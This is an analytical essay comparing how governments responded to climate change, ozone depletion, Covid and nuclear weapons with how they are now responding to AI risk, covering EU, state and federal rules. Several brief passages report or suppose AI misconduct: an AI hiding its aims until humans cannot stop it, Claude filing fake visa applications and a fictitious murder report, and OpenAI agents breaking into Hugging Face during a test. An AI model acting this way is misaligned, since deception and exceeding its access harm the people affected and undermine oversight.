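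Organized opposition also slowed climate policy. Oil, coal and car companies financed the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against binding limits and stressed doubts about the science, even though Exxon's own scientists had forecast warming quite accurately. AI companies have been much more open. The heads of several signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and *To Address AI Risks* counts this openness as an advantage over the climate case. But a company can warn about a danger and still fight any particular law to address it. Opponents of regulation also have less need to manufacture doubt about AI, because lobbyists can quote the many serious researchers who sincerely doubt that catastrophe is likely.

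The last cause is existing capital. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and its owners lose money if a government closes it after ten. Ending emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles, furnaces and heating systems in every country, at a cost of many trillions of dollars. *To Address AI Risks* calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial in comparison, which is plausible for testing and security. But a footnote excludes the value of what people give up by not rushing ahead, which could be enormous if governments slowed AI down. Investors have also put huge sums into data centres expecting AI to keep improving, so they have a strong reason to oppose pacing, even though it wouldn't require anyone to demolish a data centre.

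### Does AI give governments better tools or worse ones?

Governments could control frontier AI through a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Greenhouse gas emissions come from cars, cement works, rice fields and cattle, so they have no comparable bottleneck. Even China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce less than 60% of the world's fossil CO2.

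If the political will existed, a rule for frontier AI could therefore take effect much faster than a climate treaty. The last and possibly longest part of the delay on climate might take only months for AI. But this advantage would fade as other developers caught up, and a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

The most obvious difference on the other side is that AI is changing faster than the climate. Governments have had decades to try a climate policy, watch it fail and try another. A law on AI that took as long as the Kyoto Protocol to enter into force would apply to systems very different from those it was written for.

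Scientists also understand how emissions cause warming far better than anyone understands how AI might cause a catastrophe. They can measure CO2 directly, at 427.7 parts per million in 2026, and calculate roughly how much it raises the temperature. Charney's central estimate of 3°C for a doubling of CO2 still lies within the IPCC's likely range. Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI is in this way or calculate the chance of disaster from a model's test scores, so the danger should be harder to recognize. But the climate record suggests that agreement on the science speeds up government action less than researchers might hope. The Charney panel had a mechanism and an estimate of the warming by 1979, 18 years before there were binding limits on emissions.

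The two dangers also differ in how much governments can learn from mistakes. Most climate harm grows gradually. Another five years of delay adds roughly a tenth of a degree of warming, which is bad but allows people to see the damage and do more. Gradual harm can still be permanent, and UNEP warns of such damage to ice sheets, ocean currents and coral reefs. Overshooting 1.5°C could be reversed in theory, but it would be difficult. According to Mail & Guardian, returning to 1.5°C would mean taking about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 out of the air this century. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal technologies currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions.

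Some AI harms would give the same sort of feedback. If criminals used AI to break into more computers each year, governments could see the losses rise and strengthen their defences. Loss of control might give no such warning. If an AI system hid its aims until people could no longer stop it, delay would seem to do no harm until the harm was total. *To Address AI Risks* treats this as an exception to its comparison. It argues that most AI risks have no sharp threshold between safety and disaster, but that AI escaping human control would be one, and nobody knows where it lies.

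The Charney report describes a milder case of a delayed signal. Its foreword warned that the oceans would slow the visible warming, so a government that waited to see it might wait too long. Climate scientists could at least calculate this delay, but nobody can calculate how long an AI system with the wrong goals would behave well.

### What did early climate policy achieve?

Some of what governments did before 2015 was useful, despite the emissions figures. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when *To Address AI Risks* appeared. Governments helped bring the price down by paying for research and then, in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, by subsidizing buyers when solar power was still far too expensive to compete. The subsidies enlarged the market, manufacturers built bigger factories and learned to make panels more cheaply, and the lower price brought in more buyers.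 Each time the world's total solar capacity doubled, the price of panels fell by roughly a fifth.

These subsidies hardly affected emissions at first. A government that judged them after five years by the CO2 they prevented would have called them a poor use of money. Their main benefit was making it far cheaper for later governments, including those of poor countries, to cut emissions. Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising demand for energy would otherwise cause. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil CO2.

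Projected warming has fallen too, though estimates of the starting point differ. Dawn reports that the world was heading for around 4°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement, while UNEP puts the figure at 3 to 3.5°C. Current policies lead to 2.8°C by 2100, so the projection has fallen by about 0.2 to 1.2°C. Not all of the fall is due to policy. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method.

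The projections can also get worse. In 2025 UNEP expected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges, and a year later it expected 2.6°C. A co-author of the report told NDTV that the increase was due to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions to estimates of past emissions. Still, The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that, since Paris, renewable energy has boomed and supply from coal and oil has grown more slowly than forecasters projected.

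The closest AI equivalent of early solar subsidies would be funding tools that make later rules cheaper or possible. *To Address AI Risks* gives the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. A legislature can't sensibly require them until someone invents a kind that is hard to remove. Better ways to test models, or to check that a rival country is keeping to a treaty, could help in the same way.

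The comparison has two problems. First, solar panels spread because they became cheaper than coal, so even people who didn't care about the climate bought them. According to the essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to have this advantage over unsafe AI. That seems a little too pessimistic, since customers want AI that reliably does what they ask, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Second, solar panels took almost five decades to become 400 times cheaper, and AI safety research may have less than one decade.

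### What lessons do people draw for AI?

*To Address AI Risks* draws almost the opposite lesson to Hassabis's. It argues that climate campaigners succeeded through patience, and advises people worried about AI to "play a long game". They should build organizations, get to know politicians and their staff, win small victories and gradually persuade the public that AI needs regulation. The essay's best example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy in the United States. Congress could pass it because campaigners had spent decades raising public concern, and many of its details came from groups that had worked on climate policy for years.

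Decades of organizing made this large law possible, but Congress sharply cut back many of its tax credits in 2025. In 2026 the United States also left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

The advice to be patient also depends on the essay's 2023 forecast that society still had time to prepare, because the really serious risks were in the medium and long term. If that's right, gradual persuasion is a sensible plan. But if AI research is largely automated in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, a plan that took climate campaigners several decades will be far too slow. The essay partly anticipates this problem, saying that AI will probably move faster than the climate did, so either safety work has to speed up or governments have to slow AI down.

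Yet patience is compatible with starting immediately. The essay compares the task to a race that a runner can train for before knowing the route, and calls for people to begin building organizations at once. If trust and expertise take ten years to build, the work is urgent, because putting it off by five years would lose a great deal. The essay opposes panic and the hope of a quick, complete solution, but it doesn't support governments that want to wait for more evidence before hiring anyone who understands AI.

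Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both problems are now mainly political. Governments have the technology to cut emissions but lack the will to use it, and she suspects the same is becoming true of AI. Her evidence is a remark by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would probably remove much of the risk of AI systems with the wrong goals. This is one researcher's impression, and nobody has shown that such measures would work on systems much more capable than today's, whereas wind farms have already been built. Dahlgren notes that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. But if she is right that the problem is mainly political, public concern won't be enough, since many people have worried about the climate for decades without getting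 the policies they wanted.

Hassabis's proposal for a body like the IPCC would mainly help governments recognize the problem. The IPCC began quickly, with a report within two years of its founding and a treaty two years after that. It gave governments a shared account of the science, which made it harder for any of them to dismiss climate change. But its six full assessments have come five to eight years apart, and governments approve each summary line by line. An AI panel on that schedule might have published nothing since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

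Newer scientific bodies work faster. The international report on AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio comes out about once a year, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI that is also supposed to report annually. They could help governments recognize the danger sooner, which took up to 25 years with climate change. But they have no power over the later stages, when governments knew about the danger and still had to agree on who would pay.

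## When have governments acted quickly on a danger?

Governments sometimes act fast. The United States passed a $700 billion law to rescue its banks 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In early 2020 many governments shut down most public life within three months of the first reports of a new virus. But governments let companies sell leaded petrol and asbestos for decades after doctors and inspectors warned about them.

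| Danger | Credible warning | Binding measure | Time between | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, a paper in *Nature* | 1978, national bans on some sprays; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4 years; 13 years | The chemicals peak in the air around 2000 |
| Banking crisis | August 2005, a speech to central bankers | October 2008, US rescue law | 3 years | Panic eases within months |
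| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019, reports from Wuhan | 23 January 2020, Wuhan lockdown | 23 days | China's first wave fades by March |
| Year-2000 computer bug | September 1993, a magazine article | February 1998, US order to federal agencies | 4½ years | Few serious failures on 1 January 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, a letter from biologists | June 1976, US research guidelines | 3 years | Scientists put off risky experiments from 1974 |
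| Nuclear weapons | 1939, Einstein's letter to Roosevelt | 1963, partial test ban; 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 24 years; 29 years | Fewer nuclear powers than many people expected |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, a US public health conference | 1973, US limits | 48 years | Lead in Americans' blood falls 78% by about 1990 |
| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector's report | 1931, British dust rules; 1999, British ban | 33 years; 101 years | British deaths begin to fall only around 2020 |

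These lags depend heavily on which warning counts as the first credible one. The programmer Bob Bemer wrote about the year-2000 problem in 1971, and counting from then would make the lag 27 years. For the banking crisis, counting from Lehman's failure shortens the lag from three years to 18 days.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The aerosol industry responded with newspaper advertisements and personal attacks, and one trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

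The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway agreed to ban CFC sprays as early as 1978, according to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*. Sprays were easy to ban because manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants, pumps or roll-ons.

Progress then stalled. Times Higher Education blames a powerful industry lobby and the Reagan administration, and adds that the scientists' predictions kept going up and down. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7% of the ozone would eventually be lost. Its estimate rose to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4% in 1984. A government that followed the latest estimate would have been least worried in 1984, a year before British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring.

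Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three scientists who discovered the ozone hole, told Euronews (2021) that the campaign against CFCs succeeded because the hole was so tangible. Diplomats had also prepared. In March 1985, two months before the discovery was published, 28 countries met in Vienna and gave the UN Environment Programme the power to start negotiating limits, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the discovery was published, and it entered into force less than 16 months later, on 1 January 1989. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took more than seven years to go from adoption to entry into force.

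The ozone hole proved that ozone was disappearing, but the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the loss to CFCs came out only after governments had signed the 1987 deal. Governments therefore agreed to act while scientists were still arguing about the cause, although the Rapid Transition Alliance describes the hole as clear proof of the ozone depletion theory. The deal only halved CFC use. A 1990 revision set dates for ending it altogether, 2000 for industrialized countries and 2010 for developing ones.

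The treaty was easier to reach because CFCs had few producers and a good substitute. In the late 1970s the American company DuPont had a quarter of the world market for CFCs. DuPont identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. It cut back this research when the threat of regulation receded, then revived it in 1986. The prospect of regulation had therefore helped to produce the substitute that made regulating easier.

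The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than diplomats acted to protect it. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. It cites a 2022 assessment that projected ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that recovery could take up to a decade longer, partly because chemical plants leak ozone-depleting substances they use as raw materials.

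The hole also varies a lot from year to year. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and quotes a scientist who thinks it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak levels.

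### Covid-19 and the cost of a week

The world first heard of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Taiwan began inspecting passengers from the city that day. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues, but on 23 January the authorities locked down the city of 11 million people. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March and Britain on 23 March.

This was much faster than ordinary lawmaking. Everyone could see hospitals filling up, and governments already had many of the powers they needed. Ministers made England's lockdown rules under a public health act from 1984. When British ministers wanted further powers, Parliament passed a long bill in six days. The US Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in economic relief before the end of March.

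But many governments were slow compared with the virus. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). In November 2025 Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. The reduction is smaller than fivefold growth would imply, partly because people had already begun to stay at home.

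When a danger grows exponentially, the speed of a response is easier to judge in doublings than in days. Britain locked down 52 days after confirming its first cases, which is long enough for about 17 doublings at a rate of one every three days. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 12 times while a government takes four years to respond. The comparison is loose, because twice as many infections meant roughly twice the harm, while nobody knows how much more dangerous an AI system becomes when its time horizon doubles. But it suggests that a government could respond faster than any has before and still be late.

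South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 cases around 20 January 2020. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, South Korea had changed its law so that officials could approve new tests in an emergency, which allowed it to approve a COVID-19 test on 4 February. The United States had some of the world's best laboratories, but the Centers for Disease Control sent out faulty test kits that month, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February.

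Preparation also sped up vaccine development. Researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the technology behind the new vaccines when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine in March, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December.

### Nuclear weapons and the failure of early control

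In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be pursuing one. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee that month. But his government responded to the danger of a German bomb by working towards an American one, which it tested in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered without getting close to a bomb.

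Governments also turned to international control early. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy. That June the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities in every country, and offered to give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and rejected such intrusive controls.

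Both objections made sense. The Americans would have disarmed before knowing whether Stalin would keep the agreement, and the Soviets would have had to open up their country and halt their programme while only their rival had the bomb. More public alarm could hardly have solved this, because both governments already understood how destructive the weapon was. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

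The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the first major limit on nuclear weapons only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war. In July 1963, after years of fruitless talks, they agreed on a nuclear test ban in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Better ways to check on a rival might have brought a wider treaty sooner.

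The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had mixed results. President Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with alliances and American pressure. But the five countries it recognized as nuclear powers promised only to negotiate about disarmament, and the world's stock of warheads rose from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

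### The other fast and slow cases

The bank rescue was quick because the danger was obvious and the central bank already had emergency powers. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve used a power dating from 1932 to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress failed to pass the rescue law at first, but share prices then fell so sharply that enough members changed their minds. Governments did not act as quickly to prevent the crisis. In August 2005, the economist Raghuram Rajan told a gathering of central bankers that financial innovation might have made a disaster more likely, and some of his audience dismissed him.

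The rescue also shows that a law passed in a hurry can soon need fixing. The US Treasury had asked for the money to buy banks' bad mortgage assets. Less than two weeks after the law passed, the Treasury decided to put money directly into the banks instead. It could do this only because Congress had written the law broadly.

The year-2000 bug came from programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and so might read 2000 as 1900. It was unusually easy to organize a response to. Everyone knew the deadline, engineers knew how to fix the code, and a company that repaired its own systems got most of the benefit. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong. Some of that money was probably wasted, though, since countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures.

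Biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to put off certain experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to work out safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The NIH could enforce them quickly because it paid for much of the research. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, but this mattered less when hardly any companies were doing this work. The NIH later relaxed the guidelines as the feared hazards failed to appear.

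Governments took decades to act on leaded petrol, even though one company, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, dominated the American market for the additive and engineers knew of alternatives. This is a reason not to put too much weight on the number of producers when explaining how quickly governments act. They were slow because lead harmed people gradually, the damage was hard to trace to petrol, and the industry paid for much of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe. The United States eventually regulated it partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet other pollution limits. The harm from asbestos was also hard to see, since the cancers it causes often appear 20 to 50 years after exposure.

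### Sleepwalk bias

People who cite the successes often argue that pessimists leave human effort out of their forecasts. Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls this mistake *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to predict that people will walk into a disaster when they will in fact work hard to avoid it. His examples include predictions of resource shortages, the year-2000 bug and Marx's view that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution.

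Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts.

Suppose a danger has a 40% chance of causing a disaster if governments ignore it and a 5% chance if they respond, and they have an 80% chance of responding. The overall chance of disaster is 12% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%). A campaigner who warns of a 40% risk and a forecaster who predicts 12% may seem to disagree sharply even though they accept all the same figures. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving separate figures for the risk with and without a response, and suggests that this confusion may explain part of the disagreement about AI risk.

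Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a similar case about AI in November 2023. He thought many stories about AI catastrophe assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would notice the danger too late or do little about it. That year had already brought President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, hearings in Congress and the statement on extinction, while AI was still relatively harmless. Barnett expected AI to improve visibly over years and governments to tighten their rules as it did. He was more worried that they would rush and write bad rules than that they would do too little.

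Barnett was right that people would notice AI, but the response lag also includes the time governments take to act after they notice. Barnett gave a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Even this optimistic forecast leaves a 10 to 40% chance of no such rules by then, and a rule that arrives in 2034 would be late if AI companies automate their research before 2030. Attention can also fade, or change direction with an election, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

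The main reply to both writers is that alarm helps avert disasters. After publishing their calculation, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC sprays and put up with years of attacks. In the example above, suppose the campaigner adopts the forecaster's calmer figure and governments relax, so that the chance of a response falls from 80% to 40%. The risk then rises from 12% to 26%. Schubert accepts this point, and says it would be dangerous to treat sleepwalk bias as a reason to do less about existential risk.

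Surviving a danger that could have killed everyone also doesn't show that survival was likely. Imagine that 100 civilizations each face such a danger, and 60 act in time. Historians will exist only in those 60, and all of them will find that their civilization has a perfect record, so they can't tell from it whether the odds were 60% or 99%. This problem applies to nuclear war, at least in its worst forms, but much less to most of the cases in the table. Plenty of people survived asbestos and leaded petrol to record how slowly governments acted, and people would also have survived a failed bank rescue to write about it.

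Readers of Schubert's post replied with disasters that people failed to prevent despite having time, including the First World War and the 2008 crisis. He answered that he had claimed only that sleepwalking happens less often than people expect. A few examples on either side can't settle that, because it is a claim about an average. There is also evidence of the opposite bias. Wharton's *The Ostrich Paradox* (2023) describes six biases that lead people and organizations to spend too little on protection against rare disasters. For example, people often buy insurance only after a disaster, then cancel it a few years later if they haven't made a claim. So people may work harder than we expect once a disaster looks close, but still prepare too little beforehand.

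### What the cases predict for AI

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may come too fast for people to react, or it may be hard to observe, as he suggests could be true of artificial general intelligence. Voters may care more about other things. Rivalry or free-riding may hinder a response, or the problem may be technically harder than people expected.

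Loss of control could meet all of these conditions. If an AI system hid its aims, the danger would be hard to see, as it was with asbestos, rather than measurable like the ozone hole. The United States and China would also have to agree on who restrains itself first and how the other side checks, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do for nuclear weapons in 1946. Misuse looks easier for governments to act on. If criminals used AI to shut down a hospital system, governments would probably act within weeks, as they did in 2008 and 2020.

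Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but the history of leaded petrol shows that having few producers isn't enough to make governments act. DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, whereas an AI company has no equally profitable product to replace its most capable model, so it has more to lose from a ban. The biologists of 1974 had less money at stake than AI companies do now, so Asilomar is a weak guide to whether voluntary restraint would last.

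The best lesson for AI is probably that fast responses relied on earlier work. Diplomats had a mandate to negotiate before they knew about the ozone hole, South Korea already had its emergency procedure for tests, and the Federal Reserve had held its lending power for more than 70 years. None of this preparation required predicting when the crisis would come. If AI causes a frightening incident, governments will probably do what they already have the powers, staff and technical tools to do. These take years to build, so the fast cases support preparing early, even though they are evidence against the claim that governments are always slow.

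Eight cases can't show how likely governments are to act in time on AI. In five of them, a binding measure came within five years of the warning in the table. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 24% to 91%. They are far from random, because people remember famous successes and failures. Published collections of cases are also selective. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* focuses on delay, while Schubert's examples are mostly disasters that never came. A fair estimate would need a list of all the serious warnings governments received over some period, including false alarms and forgotten ones.

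## How fast are governments responding to AI?

Governments have set up AI testing institutes within months, but binding laws have taken years. The European Union could not fine the developers of frontier models until more than five years after it proposed its AI Act. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, although several states have passed their own and President Trump has persuaded six large companies to sign a voluntary accord.

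### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. It had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text. They then added rules for general-purpose models, with extra requirements for the most capable ones.

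| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the problem | White paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | 1 year 2 months |
| Deciding | Proposal, April 2021 | Final vote, May 2024 | 3 years 1 month |
| Bringing the rules into force | Final vote, May 2024 | Duties on general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 1 year 2 months |
| Gaining power to enforce them | Duties begin, August 2025 | Commission can impose fines, August 2026 | 1 year |

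The whole process took nearly six and a half years, or five years and three months from the 2021 proposal. Counting from the proposal is a little unfair, though, because it wasn't a response to frontier models. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the process took three years and eight months. The last part of the response lag, getting companies to change what they do, isn't over, and four months of enforcement powers is too short a time to judge it. But in 2025, before companies could be fined, most of the leading American developers signed a voluntary code on how to follow the new rules, though Meta refused.

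The duties on high-risk AI will start even later. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before the deadline, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Duties on uses such as hiring will now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Duties on AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

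This postponement probably matters little for catastrophic risk, since a hiring tool is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the delay became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, which shows that the EU can legislate faster when it wants to.

### American states move first

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful AI models. Three and a half years later, Congress still hasn't passed a law that does this or anything close to it.

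California has been quicker. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a fairly strict bill, although he agreed with its sponsor, a state senator, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A year later he signed a weaker bill from the same senator. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) gives the new law's starting date as 1 January 2026. That is about 12 months after the senator introduced it and nearly two years after he introduced the vetoed bill.

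The California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Jonathan Tam's *United States* lists the states that followed. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has narrower rules on whistleblowers and on reporting risks inside companies.

Utah might have joined them with a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have made large developers publish safety plans. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). For much of this period the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting, so not all of the delay in the United States was due to slowness.

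### Does a new model need government approval?

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new AI models. Developers may show the government a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order explicitly says that this system does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance.

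In practice, it is less clear whether the US government already controls the release of new AI models. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026), CNBC reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to its GPT-5.6 model. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

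Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the administration finished its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one large exemption, for cheaper models that anyone can download. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that it was also unclear how a company becomes a trusted partner.

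Developers probably don't need legal permission to release a model, but they hesitate to defy a White House that can make trouble for them in other ways. This informal power works quickly because an official can ask a company to hold back a model without waiting for Congress to vote. But a president who loses interest can drop it just as quickly, and nobody can sue to find out whether the government applied its own standard.

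### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies volunteer to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in outside auditors. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around February 2027.

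The Force soon told AI companies to report security incidents, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-October. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had filed fake visa applications and reported a fictitious murder to the police, the Force called reporting a critical national security duty and "not optional". But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the Force's statement names no penalty for companies that report late.

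On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each will also have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

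The accord gives companies three months from signing to hire auditors, which is extremely fast by the standards of lawmaking. But it has no legal force, and the companies choose and pay the auditors. They have also agreed to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check against.

### Bills before Congress

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main powers for the government |
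|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Draft text published on 2 December | Put evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, block dangerous models, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | License advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Revision outlined on 19 November | Have independent organizations evaluate models, block dangerous ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee since July | Order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident |

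The first three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let stricter state laws stand. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would have government staff test models before a company used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill in Congress had dealt directly with pacing or recursive self-improvement.

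The SAFE AI Act would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". If Congress passed the bill at the end of June 2027, those measures would begin at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

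The emergency power partly makes up for this, because it would let officials respond quickly to a danger they can already see. But during those 18 months they would have to use it without most of the new testing, so a model with hidden aims would be much harder to catch.

Lawmakers might still shorten the wait, since they haven't formally introduced the bill. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Democratic sponsor Don Beyer says Congress must act swiftly but also "get it right", and asks experts to comment on the text.

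The AI Kill Switch Act shows how quickly legislators can react. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and one that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

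Yet the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that came just before it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Four months later the bill was still in committee. Filing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so quick filing is only weak evidence that a law will come quickly.

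The original FRONTIER Act came out the same day and was cut down from a draft of a broader AI law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released the 269-page draft on 4 June. They kept only a few parts of it for the FRONTIER Act, including safety audits and incident reports. Obernolte hasn't yet put his name to Trahan's November revision, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

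Other proposals try to limit the delay reviews would cause. Under the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk also describes, the National Security Agency would get 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but a government short of testers might let a dangerous model through because time ran out.

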